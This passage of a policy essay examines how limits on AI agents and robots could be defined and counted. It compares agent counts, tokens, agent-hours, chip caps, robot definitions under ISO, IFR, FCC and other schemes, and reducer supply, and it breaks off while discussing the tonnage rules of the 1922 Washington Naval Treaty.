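Suppose a company asks an AI system to check 48 supplier contracts for a risky clause and write a report. One session (a continuous run of a model, with its own record of what it has read and done) can check them in order, which takes just under five hours at six minutes a contract. Alternatively, a coordinating session can start 48 helper sessions, one per contract, and one more to check their findings. These 50 sessions produce the same report in perhaps a quarter of an hour.

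| What counts as one agent | One session reads everything | Coordinator, 48 helpers and a checker |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 1 | 1 |
| A running copy of the model | 1, shared with other customers | 1, shared with other customers |
| A session | 1 | 50 |
| An account | 1 | 1 |
| A coordinator together with its helpers | 1 | 1 |

The definitions that give 1 in both columns are stable only because they ignore how much work the agents do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents deployed agents product by product, which is sensible for comparing safety features, but a product with a million users is still one entry. Counting running copies has the same problem, because a provider loads a model's parameters onto a group of chips once and serves many sessions from them. In Nvidia's own tests, each GB300, one of the company's newer GPUs, supported 57.5 agents at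 a time, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. A rack of 72 would support about 4,100 agents, possibly all on a single copy.

Operators could also do more work without exceeding a cap based on any of these definitions. Under a cap on sessions, the company would go back to the single long session. Under a cap on accounts, a thousand employees would share one account. If a coordinator and its helpers count as one agent, an operator could put everything it runs under a single coordinator.

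The count also depends on when it is made. If both versions of the contract job start at ten in the morning, an inspector who counts sessions at noon finds one agent in the first case and none in the second. Real traffic is similarly uneven. Coding agents produce long exchanges with many tool calls and sudden bursts of helpers, so SemiAnalysis built its newest benchmark around that pattern.

Usage data also give very different totals, depending on what is counted as an agent. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It also reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. If all 235,000 did so, their use would total 4.7 million hours a week, the same as about 28,000 sessions running day and night. The number of agents could therefore be 400,000, 235,000 or 28,000, not counting any helpers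 that the sessions started.

The MIT Media Lab has called for a census of AI agents, pointing out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring what agents can do. Anyone conducting the census would first need to choose one of the definitions above.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

The best-known estimate avoids counting agents at all, and works out how many the world's hardware could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, published by Epoch AI in October, define an agent as one continuously running session. Their calculation has four steps:

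1. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips makers can produce.
2. They convert the memory into a number of chips, expressed as GB300-equivalents.
3. They multiply the chips by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at the same time.
4. They convert agents into workers by hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so one agent running nonstop supplies the hours of 4.2 employees.

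For today's most capable models, the result equals the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Dividing by 4.2 gives about 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, and they would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

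The third step matters most, and round numbers show how it works. (These are for illustration only.) Suppose a million chips each generate 1,000 tokens per second, and each agent needs 50 tokens per second. The chips can support

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 million agents.

If a new model needs a tenth as much computation per token, each chip generates 10,000 tokens per second and the same million chips support 200 million agents.

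At Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. If Li and Bye's hardware total is anywhere near that, each chip can run only about one to five agents that use the most capable models.

The estimate is of capacity, and the number of agents in use could be much lower. Construction delays could keep chips out of use, and companies need many of them for training. Li and Bye consider a case in which only 20% of the computation is used for inference that earns revenue. That would leave 7 million to 33 million top-tier agents serving paying customers, who would have to spend between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Li and Bye expect the leading developers' annualised revenue to reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster, many of these agents will be idle.

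### Tokens and token taxes

Since a count of agents depends so much on how "agent" is defined, a drafter might prefer to measure what agents use or produce. Tokens are the obvious candidate because providers already meter them for billing.

A token from one model is not equivalent to a token from another. A large model performs far more arithmetic per token than a small one, and its tokens are usually worth more. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so a developer that switched to longer tokens would report fewer of them for the same text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* avoids this problem by assuming that all 3.4 million of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 were serving a single model, Kimi K2.6. That is a reasonable way to estimate capacity, but a law could not require everyone to use the same model.

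The drafter must also decide which tokens count. Suppose each of the 48 contracts is 10,000 tokens long. The helpers read 480,000 tokens of contract between them. The single session keeps everything it has read in view, so each time it opens a new contract it processes the earlier ones again, and the total is

10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 48) = 11.8 million tokens.

In practice, providers store the results of processing earlier tokens, so most of the repetition takes little computation. A rule that counted every token processed would still count 24 times as many for the single session as for the helpers. Counting only new tokens would treat the two alike, but inspectors would have to trust the operator's record of which tokens were new.

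Some of these problems matter less for a tax, which doesn't need to hold the total below a fixed amount. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax", for example about 3% of the money an AI company earns each time someone uses a model. Despite its name, this would tax revenue, so nobody would have to decide what a token is worth. But it would not apply to agents that a developer runs for its own research, since no customer pays for them.

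A flat tax per token would reach those agents if the developer reported them honestly, but the rate would be hard to set. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 4% to the price of a model that sells for $25 per million tokens and 200% to the price of one that sells for 50 cents. It would push customers towards large models, which use more chips per token. Bornstein and Bedi's proposed market for deployed AI would count calculations instead, so a large model's token would at least cost more than a small one's.

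### Hours and tasks

An agent-hour is one session running for one hour. This unit works well for the contract job, since the single session uses 4.8 agent-hours and the 50 sessions together use only slightly more, with the extra time going to the coordinator and checker. But sessions can run at different speeds. A chip that generates 1,000 tokens per second could serve 20 agents at 50 tokens per second or five at 200. If permits were based on agent-hours, an operator could produce the same amount of text and cut its bill by three-quarters by running the five faster agents. The saving would be smaller in practice because real chips lose some total output when they serve each user faster. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the time an agent spends waiting for a website or a person's approval.

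Counting completed tasks would measure output directly, but there is no standard task. The contract job is one task to the manager who asked for it and 48 to the helpers, and an operator under a cap would always report it as one. Someone would also have to judge whether each task had succeeded. Anthropic (2026) has done this for research by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. This method works for tracking trends across very large numbers of conversations but is a weaker basis for charging one company for a permit. Anthropic (2026) also concluded in the June edition of the same series that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

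Human-equivalent hours put different tasks on one scale, the time a person would have taken to do them. If a lawyer needs half an hour per contract, a job of 48 contracts counts as 24 hours, however many sessions share it. Of these units, this is probably the closest to what people worried about jobs want to limit. But a trainee might take twice as long as the lawyer, and the tenfold gap described earlier between METR's engineers and outside contractors suggests that the choice of person could matter even more for technical work.

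Li and Bye's comparison with employees uses a much simpler version, which treats an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's, regardless of how much each gets done. In the contract example, each agent-hour replaces five hours of a lawyer's time, so converting by hours alone would understate the agent's work by a factor of five. For a job that agents do badly, the same conversion would overstate their work.

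### Agent identifiers

A registry could instead give each agent an identifier and count the entries. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) is the main proposal of this kind. Each identifier would belong to a particular instance, such as one chat session, and would let others look up information such as its safety certificates and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Banks and online shops could refuse to deal with agents that had no identifier, so operators would have a reason to register even without inspections.

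An identifier would help trace an agent that had caused harm. It is much less useful for a cap, because it does not show how much work the agent does. If each identifier required a permit, operators would reuse one for many jobs. A user could also spread work over many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats to rules on inference. He notes that checking customers is harder for inference than for training, because training customers are large and commit to long jobs, while inference involves many small requests, often generated by software. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy.

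Identifiers work less well for counting agents inside the companies that build AI. An agent that tests training methods on its developer's own computers never has to deal with a bank or an online shop, so no outsider would notice if it lacked an identifier. These are the agents that people worried about recursive self-improvement most want to limit.

### Anthropic's measure of work led by AI

Anthropic has tried to measure the share of work those internal agents do. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much of AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how computation is divided. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February.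 The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

To produce such a figure, someone has to list the kinds of work, decide how much each counts, and judge who led the work. Making the list is a substantial project in itself. Epoch AI has published a first attempt, which rates more than sixty tasks in six categories from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates them. Epoch AI invites readers to point out missing tasks.

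The weights can change the answer more than the ratings do. Suppose a laboratory's staff used to spend 100 hours a week writing code and 100 hours choosing experiments and interpreting results. Agents now write all the code, producing eight times as much as the staff did and working at 20 times a person's speed. People still choose the experiments and interpret the results.

| How the work is weighted | Agents' share |
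|---|---|
| By the old division of staff time | 100 of 200 hours, or 50% |
| By the hours people would need for today's output | 800 of 900 hours, or 89% |
| By the hours actually spent | 40 of 140 hours, or 29% |

The eightfold rise is realistic, since Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, says this does not mean eight times as much research, but argues from standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Not all of his colleagues agree. The argument also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, some of the extra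 code in the table may be work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

The share of work that agents do can't be converted into a speed-up. If agents did 26% of a fixed workload instantly, the whole would take 74% as long as before, which is 1.35 times as fast. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to METR, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The 26% share and the doubled speed can both be right, because agents also help with work that people lead, and the workload changes.

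METR's result comes from outside Anthropic, but readers cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with legal access could see the redacted material but would still have to interpret it.

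The 26% figure is still useful. A rise from under 1% in six months is a strong signal even if the level is debatable, provided that the raters and the list of tasks stayed much the same. But the measure would work badly as a legal limit. A company that had to keep AI-led work below 20% could ask an engineer to approve each plan and then record the engineer as leading the work, and the company would also have trained the model that judged the records.

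### Limiting agents by limiting chips

There is a good reply to all these difficulties, which is that a government doesn't need to count agents to limit them. Every agent runs on chips. The largest number that can run at once is

chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent.

A cap on chips therefore limits the number of agents under any definition, even if the agents cannot be counted. The contract job takes roughly the same chip time whether it uses one session or 50. An operator can shut down a thousand sessions before an inspector arrives, but the chips that ran them stay in the racks and on the register. Nobody has to inspect customers' conversations or rate their work.

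A register of data-centre chips would miss some agents because, as Ansari points out, developers can compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. A chip cap also doesn't determine how much of the hardware runs agents. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap on research could lead a developer to run 2.7 times as many agents for customers on the same chips.

The more serious problem is that the number of agents per chip already varies with the choice of model. By Li and Bye's figures, the same hardware can run 11 to 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models. An operator could switch models without notifying the register.

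Newer chips also improve faster at running agents than at arithmetic. Nvidia's tests give 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. By commonly quoted peak speeds, a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, or 3.8 times the H200's. An owner who replaced 3.8 H200s with one GB300 would need no extra permits under a cap in TPP, but would go from about five agents to 57, an elevenfold increase. A power cap would do even worse, since Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200. (These are a seller's figures, for a large model that probably leaves an H200 server little spare memory for sessions. A smaller model would show a smaller gap.)

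The effect is less extreme across the world's chips, but still large. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Regulators could correct for this part of the effect by scoring chips with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

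No chip score can correct for models becoming cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so the number of agents each chip can run has grown more slowly than prices have fallen. The table shows how several rates would change the earlier illustration of a million chips and 20 million agents.

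| Yearly growth in agents per chip | Agents after one year | Agents after three years | Chips that would hold the number at 20 million after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 million | 160 million | 125,000 |
| 3 times | 60 million | 540 million | 37,000 |
| 9 times | 180 million | 14.6 billion | 1,400 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a government would have to take seven-eighths of the chips out of use within three years to keep the number of agents constant. Owners would be very unlikely to accept that, and it would also shut down uses of AI that don't involve agents.

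The table applies to agents of constant ability. Developers often spend their savings on larger models and longer reasoning, so the number of the most capable agents grows more slowly. A chip cap therefore limits those agents better than it limits agents in general. That may be enough for people who fear that agents will speed up AI research, but it isn't enough for those who fear lost jobs, because an agent that can do a clerk's work this year will still be able to do it when it costs a ninth as much to run.

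Plan A's American limit for 2032, 5 billion H100-equivalents, is also so high that it would do very little to protect office workers from competition with agents. That is about 1.3 billion GB300s when converted by TPP. At Nvidia's rate of 57.5 agents per chip, these could run 76 billion agents, or more than 200 for every US resident, even if chips and models did not improve after 2026. At one to five agents per chip, the rough rate for today's most capable models, they could still run 1.3 billion to 6.6 billion.

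## Whether robots can be counted

A robot has a body, so its owner can't copy or delete it the way an operator can copy or delete an agent. But a cap on robots still needs a rule for which machines count as robots and another for how much of the cap each one uses.

### The robot cap in Plan A

In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, the American cap is 80 million robots in 2032, with permits at around $200,000 each. The countries in the agreement also let their production of robots and computing hardware grow at most fourfold a year. AI-enabled industry would have to stay inside special economic zones, which inspectors would monitor much as they monitor data centres.

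The cap would slow the change in the labour market but not stop it. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%.

The number of robots a growth limit allows depends on the starting number, which depends on the definition of a robot. The table applies a limit of fourfold growth to Epoch AI's estimates of world robot production in 2025.

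| Type | Production in 2025 | Recent yearly growth | Allowed a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 4 times | 64,000 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2.3 times | 324,000 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 1.1 times | 2.3 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 1.2 times | 132 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 1.3 times | 64 million |
| All of them | 49.7 million | | 199 million |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. If they count, and makers may use the allowance for any kind of robot, the limit won't restrain humanoids for years. If only humanoids count, the limit equals their recent growth. Epoch AI doubts that this growth is a reliable trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

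The treaty would also have to specify whether 80 million is a year's production or the number of robots in use. If production quadrupled every year and no robots wore out, a year's production of 80 million would bring the number in use to about 107 million.

One reviewer, who largely endorses Plan A, expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. There is no obvious way to split it between the United States and China. An equal limit per person would shrink China's lead, and the United States would object to a limit based on the robots each country already has. Agreeing on the split and on the definition of a robot could delay the rest of the agreement, so the reviewer advises leaving robots out at first and adding them a year or two later.

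That advice makes sense if the cap is meant to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories after the deal collapses, because this danger is small at first and grows with the number of robots. It makes less sense if the cap is meant to protect workers. The reviewer's own median forecast for a large labour shock, if governments do nothing, is 2031, a year before Plan A's cap. The reviewer therefore suggests separating the robot cap from Plan A, but expects Americans to want one sooner than the Chinese government does. Also, if a country expected a later cap to depend on its existing stock, waiting would give it a year or two to build as many robots as it could.

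Losing a dispute over the definition of a robot would be expensive. At $200,000 each, permits for a category of a million machines would cost $200 billion.

### Six machines under five definitions

ISO 8373, the international standard for robot vocabulary, has the broadest of the common definitions. It defines a robot as a programmed mechanism, with a degree of autonomy, that moves around, handles objects or positions them. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that the standard's only guidance on autonomy is to consider the quality of a machine's decisions and its independence from people.

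The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, publishes the best-known statistics on robots. Its main count covers industrial robots, meaning reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulators that have at least three axes of movement and are used in industrial automation. The IFR reports service robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, separately.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. The definition includes self-driving cars, which is partly why driving jobs rank high in the paper's results.

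The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) offers definitions for legislators to copy. It defines a robot as a programmable, powered mechanical system that handles objects, moves about, or both, and moves only by contact with the ground. It leaves cars, drones and anything that propels itself through water to other laws.

The only one of the five with legal force comes from America's communications regulator. In July the FCC (2026) put foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on its list of security risks, so new models can't get the authorisation required for import or sale. The law firm Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* lists the conditions. The device must move on the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and have a sensor, controlling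 software and a network link of at least 200 kilobits per second. The rule excludes connected road vehicles, drones and fixed industrial robots, among other things.

Suppose an inspector has six entries on a list:

- a welding arm that repeats a fixed program
- a humanoid that works in a warehouse
- a robot vacuum cleaner that weighs 6 pounds and uses Wi-Fi
- a self-driving car
- a drone that flies a route by itself
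- a production cell in which twenty more of the welding arms build car bodies under one controller

The table gives the most natural reading of each definition, though lawyers could contest several entries.

| Machine | ISO 8373 | IFR, industrial | Anthropic | Foundation for American Innovation | FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
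| Self-driving car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Production cell | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 or 20 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 21 | 4 | 4 or 23 | 2 |

At Plan A's permit price, the owner would pay $400,000 under the FCC's definition and $5 million under the ISO's. Anthropic's definition and the Foundation for American Innovation's each cover four robots, but only the humanoid and the vacuum cleaner fall under both. If the owner fitted all 21 welding arms with cameras and software that adjusts each weld, Anthropic's definition would arguably cover them too, and its total would rise from 4 to 25.

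The production cell could count as one robot or twenty because the Foundation for American Innovation defines a manipulation robot as one that positions "one or more end effectors", the tools that touch the work. An owner could argue that twenty arms under one controller are a single robot, and would save $3.8 million in permits if the argument succeeded. A law could count every arm instead, but a humanoid would then count as two robots.

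The same definition covers most computer-controlled milling machines and 3D printers, so a machine shop with no robots in the ordinary sense could need permits. The think tank warns about this and advises legislators to use a narrower term, such as "articulated robot", if they don't want to cover such equipment.

Narrow definitions leave gaps, though. In November 2025 Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced a bill on humanoids, which it defines partly as having "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". A court would have to decide whether that covers a robot with two arms and a torso on a wheeled base, a design that has become popular over the past year. The GUARD Act of 2026 covers robots that move on two or four jointed limbs, which leaves out the wheeled design and anything with six legs. A $200,000 permit would give a manufacturer a strong incentive to add two legs to a four-legged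 robot.

The FCC's conditions suit the purpose of its rule, which is to stop foreign governments from spying through robots or taking them over remotely. A humanoid without a network link poses much less of that risk, but it can stack as many shelves as a connected one, so the network condition would be a loophole in a cap meant to protect jobs. The weight limit also has odd results. *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that the weight includes the dock, so the rule covers a 4-pound vacuum cleaner with a 1-pound dock but not the same machine with a light charging cable.

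Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, expects in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that arms bolted to a factory floor will fall outside the rule and mobile warehouse robots will fall inside it. It advises caution about nominally fixed devices that the owner can reposition. The FCC also does not restrict robots that people already own, models it has already authorised, or sales to federal agencies, all of which a cap would have to include.

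Plan A's economic zones might avoid part of the problem. If the cap applied only to machines inside a zone, inspectors could record everything that went in or out, and nobody would need to classify vacuum cleaners in people's homes. But a company could then put humanoids to work in homes, shops and hospitals without permits, unless the law kept them out.

### The dispute over China's robots

Statisticians have had trouble with robot totals even when no permits depended on them. The IFR reported that China had 470 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, third in the world and ahead of Germany (429) and Japan (419). China had about 1.76 million industrial robots at the time, which implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. That is close to an official Chinese series that excludes private companies and the self-employed, but China's economic census found more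 than 100 million manufacturing workers. With 100 million workers, the density would be 176 robots per 10,000, well under half of Germany's.

That dispute is about the number of workers, so it would matter for a treaty that gave each country permits in proportion to its workforce, but it need not matter for a cap on total robots.

Counts of the robots themselves also disagree. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that the country produced about 556,000 industrial robots in 2024. The IFR counted 542,000 installed worldwide that year, including 295,000 in China, and foreign manufacturers supplied a good share of the ones installed in China. The two bodies are almost certainly counting different sets of machines. A treaty based on each government's existing statistics would therefore start with two incompatible totals, even if every party reported honestly.

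### Counting something other than bodies

Even with an agreed definition, a toy-sized machine and a heavy industrial arm each count as one robot. Four-legged robots start at about $1,600, so a flat $200,000 permit would cost 125 times as much as the cheapest one. A drafter could look for a unit that follows size or usefulness more closely. The table compares three typical machines, using round numbers for illustration.

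| Unit | Welding arm | Humanoid | Vacuum cleaner | Humanoids that equal one arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payload | 200 kg | 20 kg | 0 | 10 |
| Powered joints | 6 | 30 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hours worked in a year | 6,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 2 |

The arm equals ten humanoids by payload and a fifth of one by joints, so the choice of measure changes its count by a factor of fifty. For chips, the choice changed the H20's count by a factor of eight, from 0.15 to 1.2 H100s.

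Payload is easy to check, since manufacturers publish it and an inspector can test it with a weight. But it is a poor measure of how many jobs a robot could do. A machine that sorts pills or assembles phones lifts only grams, so a payload cap would hardly restrict it.

An inspector can also count joints by looking at the machine or its design documents. The total depends heavily on the hands. Epoch AI reports that the current version of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, so its two hands have more than three times as many joints as the whole humanoid in the table. A cap on joints would push manufacturers towards simple grippers. Their robots might lose little capability, because the company Physical Intelligence has used software to do high-precision tasks with such grippers.

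Onboard computing is an appealing unit because the register of AI chips could cover it, but Plan A's chip cap would do almost nothing to limit the number of robots. The Foundation for American Innovation says that highly autonomous robots carry a GPU, while traditional factory arms run on simpler controllers. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer designed for robots, peaks at about 1,035 trillion 4-bit operations per second by commonly quoted figures. That makes its TPP about 4,140, or 0.26 of an H100's. If each of 80 million robots carried one, they would add up to 21 million H100-equivalents, which is about as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025 but only 0.4% of the plan's cap for the United States.

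A separate cap on onboard chips would be easy to get around. Only the software that controls a robot's movements has to run on the robot. The software that decides what to do next can tolerate a short delay, so a company could run it in a data centre and fit the robot with a smaller chip.

Counting hours worked would at least distinguish a robot that runs all day from one that spends most of the day on its charger. A cap on the number of robots encourages owners to run each one as long as possible. If a $200,000 permit lasts five years, it adds about $19 to the cost of each hour for a robot that works 40 hours a week, and $5.50 for one that works 20 hours a day. If all 80 million robots worked 20 hours a day, they would work as many hours as 280 million full-time employees. Roughly 160 million people have jobs in the United States today.

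Inspectors could read a robot's working hours from a sealed meter. A cap on those hours would encourage owners to buy faster robots, and whoever drafts the cap would need to decide whether a robot waiting for its next parcel counts as working.

Of these units, labour replaced is closest to what worries most supporters of a robot cap, and it is the hardest to measure. Anthropic finds that robots can already perform tasks that make up 34% of American working hours, but they are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. A unit based on what robots can do would therefore give a total roughly a hundred times as large as one based on what they can do more cheaply than people.

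The figure also changes with the workplace. The study separates tasks that robots can do only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines, from those they can do in a tidy warehouse or on an unpredictable road, according to a Korean news report, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026). A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. An official would have to judge what fraction of a welder the robot replaces, and the answer would differ between two factories with the same model.

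Anthropic's results also suggest that a cap might not restrict anyone. If robot prices keep falling as they have, it would take 40 years for robots to become cheaper than people for 10% of job tasks. On that trend, companies would have little use for 80 million industrial robots in 2032, and permits would be nearly worthless. Plan A assumes that advanced AI will break the trend. Planning for that seems reasonable, since an unnecessary cap would add little more than paperwork, but the assumption means that nobody can estimate the price of a permit from today's market.

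### Software updates

A robot's output depends on its software, which the owner can replace overnight. Suppose a warehouse has 10,000 robots that each sort 300 parcels an hour, and an update raises this to 450. The warehouse now has the output of 15,000 of the old robots, but the register still lists 10,000, with the same serial numbers, payloads and joints. If updates raised output by 20% a year, after five years 80 million robots would do the work of about 200 million.

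Updates can also change how autonomous a robot is. The Foundation for American Innovation sorts control systems into three levels. A non-autonomous system follows a script or a remote operator. A low-autonomy system adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect, but a person has specified the possible sequences of actions in advance. A high-autonomy system works out the sequence itself, so an owner can just tell the robot to load the dishwasher. The same body can run at any of these levels, depending on its software and, for high autonomy, on access to enough computing power.

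A drafter who wants to cap only highly autonomous robots can count either the robots running software that makes them highly autonomous or all the robots able to run it. If the law counts only robots running the software, a single update could leave the owner of 10,000 low-autonomy robots needing 10,000 permits, at a total cost of $2 billion. To avoid paying, the owner could reinstall the old software before each inspection. Counting every robot able to run the software is easier to check, because an inspector can look at the hardware. But owners would pay for abilities they may never use, and, as with onboard chips, the inspector may underestimate a robot that gets its plans from a data centre.

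Regulators could try to control the updates. The FCC's general rules forbid changes to equipment on its list, including changes to software. When the FCC added robots in July, it waived this rule for models it had already authorised, so those models can receive updates that protect consumers until at least January 2029. Without the waiver, owners would have been unable to fix security flaws in robots they were still allowed to use. A cap that restricted updates would also block security fixes unless the regulator could distinguish them from improvements, and a single update often contains both.

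Chips have this weakness too, and drafters still propose to cap them. But a chip has a peak speed that no update can exceed, and that speed can serve as a unit. A robot has mechanical limits on how fast it moves and how much it lifts, but most robots today are limited by their software. The maximum number of parcels a humanoid could sort, calculated from its mechanical limits, would be far above what it sorts now.

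### The case for a robot register

A government can still count robots as objects. The United States has more than 280 million registered motor vehicles, over three times the number of robots in Plan A's cap, and every modern car has a 17-character identification number. Aircraft carry registration marks on their bodies. Drones must also be registered if they weigh more than 250 grams or fly for business.

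Vehicle law also shows that an imperfect definition can work. Jurisdictions differ on whether mopeds, tractors and golf carts are motor vehicles, but their registries still function. The FCC's list of authorised models would be a useful starting point for a robot register, because any model with a wireless link must be authorised before sale. The register would add each unit's serial number and its owner's name.

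But the details of these registries matter for a cap. An American who flies drones for fun registers once for all of them, while a business registers each drone. This is fine for tracing the owner after an accident, but it means there are fewer registrations than drones. Car registration works partly because police can see number plates on the road. A robot in a private warehouse may never go outside, so enforcement would depend on inspectors with a right to enter, as it does for chips.

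Supporters of a register can add that robots are hard to manufacture in secret. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, though companies can convert a car plant in the United States in 6 to 10 months. Inspectors could record each humanoid as it left the factory. Drones are an exception, since workshops in Ukraine began making them without any traditional factories and increased production to more than 2 million a year after Russia's invasion.

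### Tracking precision reducers

Scarce parts such as reducers could provide a second check, much as memory does for chips. A reducer is a set of gears that trades a motor's speed for force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers.

Epoch AI compared the world's supply of each part with the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which bear the load in joints like the thighs, and the humanoid needs six. They make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, and it needs four. Both supplies run out at the same point:

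3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

That is about 30 times the production of 2025, assuming no reducers go to other machines. Cameras, batteries and bearings impose no comparable limit, because other industries already buy them in very large numbers.

An inspector could use the same arithmetic on a single company. Suppose suppliers report selling it 600,000 planetary reducers, enough for 100,000 humanoids. If the company declares 90,000 humanoids and has 20,000 reducers in its storeroom, 40,000 are unexplained, enough for more than 6,000 robots. Some may have been used in repairs, so the company would need to keep the broken reducers as evidence.

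Reducers are a much weaker control point than advanced chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily to take business from Japanese ones. Epoch AI considers a fourfold increase in reducer output by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges. Factory arms also use reducers, so a sale doesn't show what kind of robot the buyer is making. A robot on wheels needs fewer reducers than one with legs.

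The shortage would also be over by the time Plan A relied on it. If the 80 million American robots were all humanoids of Epoch AI's design, they would contain 480 million planetary reducers, or 160 years of current production. An industry that had built that many robots by 2032 would have reducer factories in many places, and inspectors would find it easier to count finished robots than reducers.

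## Writing a permit around an imperfect unit

Governments have set limits on warships, nuclear weapons, greenhouse gases and fishing fleets without a perfect unit for any of them. They relied on conventions, which are counting rules that everyone accepts for a deal even though they are partly arbitrary. Some of these conventions held up well, but others led people to build odd ships or let the real total grow while the official one stayed the same.

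### Warships by the ton

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited the total weight of their battleships and battle cruisers. The text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A ship's weight depends on what it has on board, so the drafters defined a "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or spare water for the boilers.

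Tonnage is a crude measure of fighting power, but anyone could add it up. Each country also had to report the length, width and draught of its new ships, so a rival's engineers could roughly check their weight. The race to build battleships stopped for more than a decade.

The unit worked less well for ships that already existed, because the treaty let them keep the ratings their own navies had given them. The Admiralty told Parliament that its official list gave standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty (Hansard, 1929). Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, recounts that the British revealed in 1927 that their older measure, "legend tons", had understated their fleet, which came to about 604,000 tons instead of the treaty's 558,950. Britain had broken no rule, but the difference was more than the weight of the largest battleship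 the treaty allowed.

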